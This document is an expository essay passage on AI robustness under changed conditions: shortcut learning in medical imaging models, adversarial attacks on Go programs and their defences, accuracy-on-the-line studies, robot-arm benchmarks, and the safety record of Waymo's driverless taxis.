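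In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) measured how far a pneumonia-detection model's results carry over between hospitals. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

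| Training data | New X-rays from the same source | X-rays from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai), 0.725 (Indiana) |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH), 0.756 (Indiana) |
| NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.931 | 0.815 (Indiana) |

The model trained on X-rays from both hospitals appears much better than the others, with an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test images. But when Zech and colleagues tested it on each hospital separately, it scored only 0.733 on the NIH images and 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai. The pooled score was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed signs of pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. As a result, about 91% of the pneumonia images in the pooled data came from Mount Sinai, and 80% of the others came from the NIH. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image achieves an AUC of 0.861 on these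 data.

The images also contained enough information to identify the hospital. Zech and colleagues trained a network to do this, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sources. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right, but the network could also identify the hospital from most other parts of the image alone.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the inflated score, the researchers built artificial datasets that differed only in those rates. With a 5% pneumonia rate at each hospital, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana, so an engineer who saw only the scores from the two hospitals would have chosen the model that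 did worse in Indiana.

The evidence that performance actually fell outside the training hospitals is less firm. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its results have wide margins of error. Only three of the five comparisons in the table show a statistically significant fall. The model trained on both hospitals also did at least as well in Indiana as the other models. Its score of 0.931 overestimated how well it would do there, but there is no clear evidence that training on two hospitals made the model worse.

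Researchers reported that models could accurately detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained models in the same way and found that they lost half their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. The training images with COVID-19 came from scientific publications and websites, and those without it came from the NIH, so any systematic difference between the two sources perfectly separated the images with COVID-19 from those without it. Pasting in a left-right marker of the style more common in the COVID-19 images raised the models' estimate of the odds of disease. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect.

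The researchers then trained models on a second dataset, whose images all came from the Valencia region of Spain. These models also scored well on new images from their own dataset and poorly on images from the first. Using similar sources was not enough to remove the shortcuts.

Testing a model at another hospital can fail to expose a shortcut that works in both places. DeGrave and colleagues found that patient positioning differed between COVID-19 and other images in both of their datasets, so some of the performance on the outside test may have had nothing to do with the disease. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a similar danger with collapsed lungs. Many X-rays of this condition show a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on tubes could pass a test at any hospital that treats the condition this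 way, and then miss the untreated patients who need the diagnosis most.

Careful data curation helps avoid shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses classifiers that each look for one kind of shortcut. It reports differences in sharpness and contrast between sick and healthy patients' images in COVIDx, a public dataset from computer scientists, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Engineers can also train a model to ignore a known shortcut. In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020), a pneumonia model trained to ignore whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back did better at outside hospitals than an ordinary model.

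Neither method removes the need to test again. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 model on two datasets from the same institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the dataset it was developed from and 0.67 on the other, which included patients from almost a year later. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* reports that shortcut learning is not limited to COVID-19 or to particular network designs, and that more data does not necessarily fix it. Stanford HAI reports that researchers also found misleading cues in text, in a collection of two million comments from news sites. The same researchers found that many popular benchmarks for performance in new conditions contain no shortcut that would hurt a model in those conditions, so a good result on them does not show that the model ignores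 shortcuts.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to a trick

Hospitals differ in their cameras, patients and practices. Such differences can't cause failures in the board game Go, where two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. The rules are complete and the board is always the same, so only the opponent varies.

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, had become far better than any human by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query its network about any position, but could not see the network's internal values. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

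KataGo searches through possible continuations before each move, and more search makes it stronger. With 4,096 search steps per move, it is much stronger than the best human players, but the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. With ten million steps per move, which would take a good home computer over an hour, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

The adversary loses to amateurs but beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, although it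 had never trained against either program.

These results do not fit the idea that playing strength is a single number. In the Elo system, a common way to rate players, a player rated A can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

per game against a player rated B. A win rate of 97.3% corresponds to a lead of about 620 points. The adversary would therefore have to stand 620 points above KataGo, KataGo far above the amateurs, and the amateurs above the adversary. No three numbers can satisfy all of this. KataGo's rating reflects only the opponents it had played, and they did not attack it in this way.

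The rating was good enough for most users. Enthusiasts and professionals had practised with KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the weakness before them. The ring was an unplanned situation, even though the rules had always allowed it. Such a weakness becomes a serious problem when somebody has a reason to look for one, as a criminal might in an automated trading system.

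### What the defences achieved

Once the attack was public, KataGo's developer could plan for it. From December 2022, 0.08% of the program's training games started from positions with such rings. By May 2023 the original adversary lost all 50 games against an updated version, even when KataGo searched only 32 steps per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of 400 games against the same version searching 4,096 steps per move.

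Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence after it had run for longer, along with two others. A new adversary won 56% of games against KataGo's May 2024 network, even at 65,536 search steps. Another won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 steps, using a trick in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and which did not involve rings.

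For the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds, so that each learned to beat the other's latest version. The final KataGo lost only a few per cent of games to the attacks it had trained against. A new adversary, with less than 5% of its computing power, then beat it in 81% of games when KataGo used 512 search steps. When KataGo searched more deeply, using 4,096 steps, this adversary won only 4% of games, but the last adversary from the nine rounds still won 42% at 65,536 steps.

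The third defence was a different type of neural network. KataGo's developer had suggested that its network judged groups of stones too locally to understand large rings, so Tseng and colleagues built a strong Go program around a vision transformer. It still lost 78% of games to an adversary at 65,536 steps, so the old design was not the cause. The researchers suspect that the cause is training by self-play, because a program that only plays against copies of itself may never explore such positions.

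The defences did increase the computing power needed for attacks, and Tseng and colleagues found that protecting a program against any one fixed attack takes little computing power. They think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect it against all of them. The obstacle is finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computing power as the defence in their nine rounds. Human players don't need such a collection because the different rings look much alike to them and are about equally easy to defend against.

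## Does a higher score bring robustness with it?

In some of these experiments, the better system also coped better with change. BiT beat ResNet-50 on every kind of distorted photograph, and the Go adversary won less often when KataGo searched more deeply. If this holds generally, developers can raise the ordinary score and expect robustness to improve too, and separate stress tests matter less than the chest X-ray failures suggest.

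### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for such a rule by training more than 3,000 image models, from simple statistical classifiers to large neural networks. They tested each model on new images from the source of its training data and again on images from a changed source. On most datasets, when the two accuracies were plotted against each other, the points lay close to a straight line. They should have been widely scattered if success in the changed conditions depended mainly on which patterns a model happened to learn.

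The table shows how close the models lie to a straight line. R² is the share of the variation in one accuracy that the line accounts for, so a value of 1 would mean that every model lies exactly on it.

| Change between the two tests | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, collected afresh in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet photographs, collected afresh in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
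| Small photographs with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images from later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras, models pre-trained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| The same, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

The models lost a predictable amount of accuracy in the changed conditions. Training a model for longer, adjusting its size or giving it more images from the same source shifted its accuracy in both the original and the changed conditions, but the relationship between the two stayed the same.

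The lines are straightest on a probit scale, which converts a percentage into standard deviations of a bell curve. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. Miller and colleagues show how such a line can arise in a simplified setting, where a classifier has to separate two clouds of points. The change in conditions multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their width by γ, and also moves their centres in a random direction. For a linear classifier,

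probit(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · probit(ordinary accuracy)

With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, values from a simulation, a model with 90% ordinary accuracy falls to about 82%, and one with 99% falls to about 95%. The random movement hardly matters if the points have many thousands of dimensions, because a random direction is then almost certain to be nearly at right angles to the one the classifier relies on.

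This argument assumes that the change is unrelated to the model. Someone who knows the model can choose the direction of change that most harms its performance, and the formula then fails. KataGo's adversary had trained against it, which is roughly this situation, so the Go results do not contradict the line.

The line can also break down without an opponent. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to the small photographs, the line fit poorly, with an R² of only 0.44. In the Camelyon17 dataset, models had to detect tumours in tissue samples from a hospital that had supplied no training images. Models with 95% accuracy on the ordinary test scored at the new hospital between 95% and about 50%, which is no better than guessing. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Miller and colleagues can explain part of the result with noise, but they have no general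 theory of which changes produce a line.

These results are compatible with underspecification because the models ranged from poor to excellent, and differences in skill over such a wide range can easily outweigh the differences between equally good copies of a model.

### Consistent answers from language models

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, make a similar case for language models and draw a bolder conclusion. They gave nine models 100 questions from each of six datasets and asked each question in 24 versions. The versions combined two wordings, two different numbers of worked examples, three treatments of the text and two settings for output randomness. One treatment replaced the spaces with a different character, and another added random characters at both ends of the text.

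A model counts as consistent on a question only if its answers to all 24 versions agree. Across all pairs of model and dataset, performance explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency. On IMDB, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, the models scored between 95% and 97% and were consistent on 81% to 94% of the reviews. This is more consistent than the scores alone would suggest, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with errors falling at random among the versions, would get all 24 right on only about 48% of reviews (0.97²⁴ ≈ 0.48).

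Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that researchers may need to focus less on measuring and improving robustness, since it is likely to develop as scores rise. They also suggest that models are ready for practical use on older tasks they have mastered.

Part of the correlation follows from the definitions, since a model that answers every version of every question correctly is also 100% consistent. Models can also easily be more consistent than if their errors were random, because some questions are harder than others regardless of wording. But the models could have been consistent on the difficult datasets by repeating the same wrong answers, and this evidently happened too rarely to disturb the trend.

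A more serious problem for buyers is that the 92.4% comes from comparing tasks as well as models. Average scores ran from 45% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 97% on IMDB, and almost every model answered consistently on easy tasks. The score is less useful to a buyer choosing a model for one task. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b scored within a point of each other, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller one on 56%. With 100 questions each, that gap is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

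The smaller model answered 44 questions in 100 differently depending on details that should not matter. This was not visible in the average score, which Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found varied very little between versions, so almost as many answers must have become right as became wrong.

The researchers acknowledge that the study covers only classification, where a model picks from a fixed set of answers. This leaves out software agents, whose long sequences of actions give them many more chances to be inconsistent. They also acknowledge that it covers only models with openly available weights, and that the results may not carry over to very different designs. A more important limit here, which they do not list, is that all 24 versions are anticipated variation. The researchers wrote them in advance, and the right answer is the same in each. The results support a fairly narrow expectation,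 that a model which has mastered a classification task will mostly give the same answer when someone rewords the question. Even on IMDB, between 6 and 19 reviews in 100 failed this test. The study did not test unplanned situations, so it gives little reason to cut back on robustness work in general.

### Benchmarks that still reward shortcuts

Shortcuts should break the linear correlation between ordinary scores and scores under changed conditions, because they raise the ordinary score and can fail when conditions change. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that researchers rarely see this because shortcuts keep working in most of the benchmarks they use. The paper calls such benchmarks misspecified because a model can rely on every correlation in its training data, dependable or not, and still do well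 in the supposedly difficult conditions.

A model can score higher on an ordinary test and still be less robust, as ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in different colours, shows. In its three parts, colour points to the right answer for 90%, 80% and 10% of the digits, so a rule that uses only colour would get those scores. Suppose another model ignores colour and scores 75% on every part. Researchers who train on the 90% part and test only on the 80% part would wrongly conclude that the colour rule is more robust, because they would see the mistake only if they tested on the 10% part. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) reports a similar pattern in several standard training methods, which kept high accuracy on the 90% and 80% parts but did poorly on the 10% part.

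A well-specified benchmark needs a change of the kind in the 10% part. According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, the misleading correlation must either reverse in the test data or become much weaker relative to the real signal. Accuracy on the line disappears when a benchmark meets the condition that Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive, but most of the leading datasets they examined still show the line. Stanford HAI says they drew on the DomainBed and WILDS collections. Miller and colleagues also took their satellite and wildlife images from WILDS. To build better benchmarks, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for events, such as a pandemic, that upset old correlations without researchers' help.

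"Misspecified" here means unsuitable for testing whether models resist shortcuts, but the same benchmark can suit other purposes. A company that wants to know whether its best satellite-image model will still be the best in three years gets a useful answer from testing on images taken three years later, and it may not care whether the model uses a shortcut that lasts. How reassuring the line is in general depends on how often real changes reverse a shortcut, and nobody has a random sample of real changes from which to estimate this.

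Some evidence suggests that the reversals are already present in the usual benchmarks but are hidden by averaging. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a search method to find groups of test cases on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. Such a search could find some of these groups by chance, but the cases in each group shared recognisable features, and some groups made up more than half of the changed test set. As with the hospital's averages, models with higher ordinary accuracy can do better on the whole set but worse on many of the cases in it.

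*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that mislabelled or otherwise noisy training data can also turn the correlation negative when the inputs contain many features irrelevant to the answer.

Better benchmarks may not yield a single measure of resistance to shortcuts. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared benchmarks built to measure it and found that the best methods on one did poorly on another. They advise engineers to choose the method that does best on the benchmark most similar to their own problem.

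### Robot arms that repeat the training movement

Some of the most drastic failures were in robotics. LIBERO is a widely used benchmark in which a simulated robot arm does jobs such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. The models that control the arm receive camera images and a written instruction, and many succeed in more than 90% of attempts.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, note that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, except that the objects start in very slightly different places. When the researchers moved the objects further, two of the three models they tested, OpenVLA and π0, scored zero once the displacement passed 0.2 units in the simulator. The third, π0.5, lasted until about 0.4 units. In other trials, the researchers took the bottle away, and the arm still reached for the place where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced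 the instruction with random letters, the arm still reached for the salad dressing. The trained movement evidently depended very little on the bottle or the words.

Some of the changes in LIBERO-PRO give the arm a different task, so failing them shows difficulty with a new task more than a lack of robustness. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change that mostly kept the task the same and altered its circumstances. The table gives the success rates of six of the models under four of these changes.

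| Model | Ordinary test | New background | Reworded instruction | Moved camera | Different starting pose of the arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 92.4% | 81.5% | 59.7% | 37.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3% | 92.5% | 73.2% | 16.8% | 43.7% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 80.0% | 71.8% | 4.3% | 50.3% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 78.5% | 61.0% | 15.8% | 6.6% |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 67.7% | 63.3% | 66.4% | 24.8% |
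| WorldVLA | 79.1% | 14.5% | 44.2% | 0.3% | 30.2% |

How well the ordinary score predicts robustness depends heavily on what changes. Across all ten models, its correlation with success is 0.95 when the background is new, but only about 0.5 when the camera is moved. Without the two weakest models, the correlations are 0.84 and 0.11. The exact values mean little, because there are only ten models and several are versions of one another, but the difference is large. Among reasonably good models, the ordinary score barely predicts which ones can cope with a moved camera. The robot's design is a better predictor. Two versions of OpenVLA-OFT differ by less than two points on the ordinary test, but the one that also uses a camera on the arm's wrist succeeds more than three times as often when the main camera is moved.

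Rewording the instruction did comparatively little damage to OpenVLA-OFT's success rate because the model made little use of the words. When Fei and colleagues gave it no instruction at all, its success rate on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task. A model that ignores its input could in principle look robust in any study that measures robustness by consistency, including that of Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, although their models could hardly have scored 97% on film reviews without using the text. To rule this out, testers need some altered inputs for which the answer should stay the same and some for which it should change.

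Newer models cope much better with the seven changes. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports an 87.8% success rate across all seven, 2.1 points higher than π0.5. The best of the ten models in 2025 averaged about 73%, although the two averages may weight the changes differently. When the arm starts in a different pose, the new model succeeds in 96.2% of attempts, while none of the earlier ten exceeded 50.3%. Moved cameras and large rearrangements of the scene are still difficult.

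During that year, the best ordinary score rose only from 97.6%, among the ten models, to 98.2%, for the new one, so anyone who followed only that score would have missed most of the progress. That progress was on changes that have been public since October 2025, so they are anticipated variation for anyone who has built a robot model since. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) follows the LIBERO-PRO procedure of reporting each kind of change separately, with 200 attempts for each combination of task group and change. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) likewise treat robustness as something evaluators must measure rather than assume.

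### Where the correlation can be trusted

A higher score is a fairly good sign of robustness when the cues the model learned still lead to the right answers after a change. This is mostly the case with new photographs of the same kinds of object, satellite images from later years and new table surfaces. A higher score is an unreliable sign when the change reverses a shortcut the model learned or moves things whose positions it has memorised, and it can be worthless when an opponent chooses the change. Scores are also better for telling good models from poor ones than for choosing among good ones.

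It can be hard to know beforehand whether a change will produce a line. Tissue samples from another hospital seem no bigger a change than wildlife photographs from another camera, but the tissue samples produced no line. The hospital manager with the letter-routing model would therefore have to check. If she has kept several earlier versions, she can test them all on a few hundred letters from the second hospital and plot the results against their scores at her own. If the points form a line, she can use it to estimate how the next version will do there, as long as the engineers build that version in much the same way. This condition matters because pre-training on other images gave the wildlife models a different line.

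For this she needs letters from the second hospital labelled with the correct departments, so she has to know which change is coming. She can't draw a line for the implant manufacturer's warning, because she has no such letters to test the earlier versions on and doesn't know she needs any.

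## What must be shown before a car may drive without a human?

A company that wants to take the driver out of a car has the same problem as the hospital manager, but with more at stake. It can test the car on the roads and in the situations it knows about, but sooner or later the car will meet a situation the company didn't think of, with no human driver to take over.

Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has faced this problem. Its driverless taxis carry passengers in 15 American metropolitan areas (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). They injure people much less often than human drivers do, but they have also held up an ambulance during a power cut, driven into floodwater and entered closed freeway lanes where people were working.

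### The crash record

By the end of June 2026 the taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes on ordinary streets with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the table are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated with the Poisson distribution, which describes how much a count of rare, independent events varies by chance. They don't include any uncertainty in the human crash rate.

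| Crashes with | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

Waymo's researchers base the human figures on police reports and traffic counts from the counties where the taxis operate. They leave out freeways and give more weight to the districts where the taxis drive most. For Waymo, they count every crash that meets the definition, whoever caused it. An estimated 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so the researchers raise the human injury rate to compensate. This correction is uncertain, but without it the taxis would still have had about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The other two rows have no such correction, which probably makes Waymo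 look slightly worse than it should.

The method has passed peer review. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the first 56.7 million miles, and eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports the result as an 85% reduction in serious injuries. Waymo did the research itself, but it publishes the crash report identifiers so that others can repeat the count. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* cites the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, in which the taxis' crash rate per mile is falling. Crashes in Los Angeles still tripled in a year because there were so many more taxis.

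The comparison may favour the taxis, because the human drivers include drunk people and people in old cars without modern safety equipment. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, tested the effect of older cars using claims from 25 million miles. The taxis had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer cars explain very little of the gap. The same adjustment can't be made for drink, because nobody knows how many miles drunk people drive. The comparison also ignores the time of day and includes almost no driving in snow. A taxi on its way to a customer has no one inside to hurt, which lowers its injury rate, but the reduction in airbag crashes is about as large. None of these factors looks large enough to account for a fivefold difference in injuries.

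More troubling, the figures pool every version of the software since the service began, most of which are no longer in use, so they may not show a fault that a new version introduces. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its taxis because some had passed stopped school buses. The filing with NHTSA (the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American regulator of vehicle safety), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, limits the fault to software released from 20 August 2025 and before 5 November. One taxi slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then drove on before the bus had folded in its stop sign. Because the taxi hit nobody, the incident did not worsen the crash rate.

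### What a run without failures can show

The table has no separate row for deaths because Waymo considers 271 million miles too few for comparing death rates, and the arithmetic supports this.

Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that such a run leaves plausible, one sets this probability to 5%:

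(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is nearly −p, so

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a robot that has made 50 cups of coffee without an accident may still have an accident rate of 6%.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the same reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at the time. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is no worse, its makers need

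n ≈ 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years. Measuring the death rate, as opposed to putting a ceiling on it, takes far longer. The relative error of a count of k deaths is about 1.96/√k, so an estimate within 20% requires some 96 deaths, and at the human rate that means 8.8 billion miles.

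Waymo's taxis had driven almost 275 million miles by June 2026, but that total alone doesn't show how close they were to passing the test. The test requires a run with no deaths, and Waymo reports deaths only together with serious injuries. The national death rate is also the wrong benchmark for city streets, because it includes freeways and country roads. Strictly, the count should restart with every new version of the software. A test based on serious injuries needs far fewer miles. Human drivers have 0.21 such crashes per million miles in these cities, so about 14 million miles without one would have been enough to show that the taxis matched them.

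Even a record without failures covers only the conditions in which the cars drove. If a condition makes up a share q of the n miles driven, the fleet has driven only qn miles in it, and the ceiling on its failure rate there is 3/(qn). If one mile in 100,000 leads through a freeway work zone (an invented figure), then 275 million miles include 2,750 such miles, and having no failures in them is still compatible with a rate of about one failure every 900 miles. The total mileage doesn't show this, just as an average score doesn't show performance on the hospital's rare device warnings unless it is cost-weighted.

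Miles are the wrong unit for measuring experience with some conditions. Waymo has driven 82 million miles in the San Francisco Bay Area, but those miles provide only one trial of how its fleet behaves when a third of the city loses power.

### The power cut

That trial came on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's engineers had planned for dark traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat them as four-way stops, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. A car that is unsure can ask a human helper, who doesn't steer, to confirm that it has chosen the safest action. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the helper sends advice and the car normally goes ahead.

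On the Saturday of the power cut, so many cars sent requests for help at once that the helpers fell behind, and the cars stayed stopped until somebody answered. Waymo later reported 1,593 stoppages to the state regulator, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Each lasted at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Other accounts report 1,500 stalled cars, but the count of stoppages may include the same car more than once.

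The consequences went beyond the traffic jams. The SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports that an ambulance lost 40 minutes and that Waymo cars blocked firefighters on two calls, one of them to the burning substation. People had to retrieve more than 60 cars by hand. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) adds that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on the company's hotline. None of this appears in the crash record, where Waymo includes crashes into its stationary cars but not the delays those cars cause.

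What went wrong becomes clearer with a little queueing arithmetic. Let N be the number of cars on the road, a the number of requests that each car makes per hour, t the time that a helper needs for one request, in hours, and h the number of helpers on duty. The helpers keep up only as long as

N · a · t < h

In an invented example, 800 cars each request help once every four hours, which makes 200 requests an hour. At two minutes per request, this is work for about seven people, so a team of twenty has plenty of spare time. If a power cut makes each car request help once an hour, the work needs 27 people. The twenty helpers can answer only 600 of the 800 requests, so after an hour 200 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait for 20 minutes. Waiting cars make no further requests, which slows the growth of the queue, but they also get in the way of other cars, which may then need help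 themselves.

An engineer who tests one car at a traffic light that has lost power will find nothing wrong. The car stops, requests help if needed, gets an answer within two minutes and crosses. She can repeat this at 7,000 traffic lights on 7,000 different days with the same result, because a helper is always available. Her trials are independent of each other, whereas the power cut put cars in this situation in a thousand places at the same time. The makers had provided for a single car at a dark light but not adequately for so many at once, and only a test of the whole fleet, including its helpers, could have revealed that.

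Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, reached a similar view two days after the event (Fortune, 2025). He saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent fault in the cars' software, and thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. Before Waymo confirmed a backlog, Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, suspected that it had mishandled requests beyond its helpers' capacity. Smith also points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others. A company that treats each car as independent may struggle to clear such a jam, because it has to free the cars in the right order.

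This situation was unplanned because Waymo's design did not adequately provide for it, even though people outside the company had thought of it. Smith calls the conditions unusual but foreseeable. He and a colleague had already asked for emergency plans that allow for overwhelmed remote assistants, and a federal advisory committee had recommended emergency planning in late 2024.

Waymo explained that it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in the early days of its service, and that they had worked well in smaller power cuts. The fleet eventually grew too large for them, which can happen without any change that makes the cars worse.

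Afterwards, Waymo gave its cars information about regional power cuts so that they hesitate less, and set up a system to handle urgent problems first. KQED reports that Waymo told a hearing in March 2026 that it had 70 remote staff for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide. The company would not say how many people it had added for emergencies. Since July 2026, California law has required operators of driverless cars to let emergency crews reach a human within 30 seconds.

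### Floods, roadworks and police officers

Four months after the power cut, an empty Waymo taxi in San Antonio drove into a flooded section of road at reduced speed, as Transport Topics (2026) reports. The flood washed it off the road. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, which for driverless cars mostly means changing the software. According to the filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might detect a flooded lane that was possibly too deep to cross, and slow down without stopping. So the engineers had thought of floods, and the car could recognise one, but it responded wrongly. As a first measure, Waymo kept the cars off faster roads where flash floods could occur. KEDT's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that Waymo considered the problem solved by October.

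Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. In April 2026, its taxis drove past closure signs and into freeway work zones near Phoenix six times, and on 18 May seven of them drove between the cones of a closed lane in the Bay Area. According to recall documents quoted by The Washington Times (2026), the cars had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the work zone, or both. Waymo stopped freeway rides and recalled 3,871 vehicles. It resumed the rides in the summer, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*.

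On 5 November three taxis drove into an active work zone on Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan explains that this was a traffic break, in which patrol cars weave across all the lanes with their lights on so that nobody can overtake. This clears the road ahead for people who have to work on it. Hogan had never seen a traffic break when he moved to California, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police because it seemed the obvious thing to do.

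California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company stopped freeway rides everywhere else on the same day. Later that month it filed two more recalls. One concerns closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other concerns crossings where a person directs traffic, for which Engadget reports that Waymo had already updated the software after a collision involving an officer. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* reports that the ban was still in force after the recalls.

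Waymo stressed that the three cars on Route 101 had hit nobody. The rule of three is too rough for so few trials, but the exact formula gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%, on the chance of a collision per visit to the work zone. Three harmless visits therefore don't rule out a better-than-even chance of a collision on each visit.

Almost everything in this record could have been foreseen. Floods, cones, school buses and police officers are all variations that engineers anticipate, and Waymo's software had some response to most of them. The problems came from rare versions of familiar things and from combinations of familiar things, such as a work zone together with another hazard that the car was trying to avoid. A list of 100 unusual conditions contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Most of these never occur or don't matter, but somebody has to find the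 ones that occur and matter.

### What to show besides a crash rate

Waymo uses its crash record as a check after its cars have driven, and doesn't claim that the record alone shows they are safe. It uses other methods to decide beforehand whether a new version of the software may drive. Engineers have developed several such methods, and each provides evidence that a crash rate doesn't.

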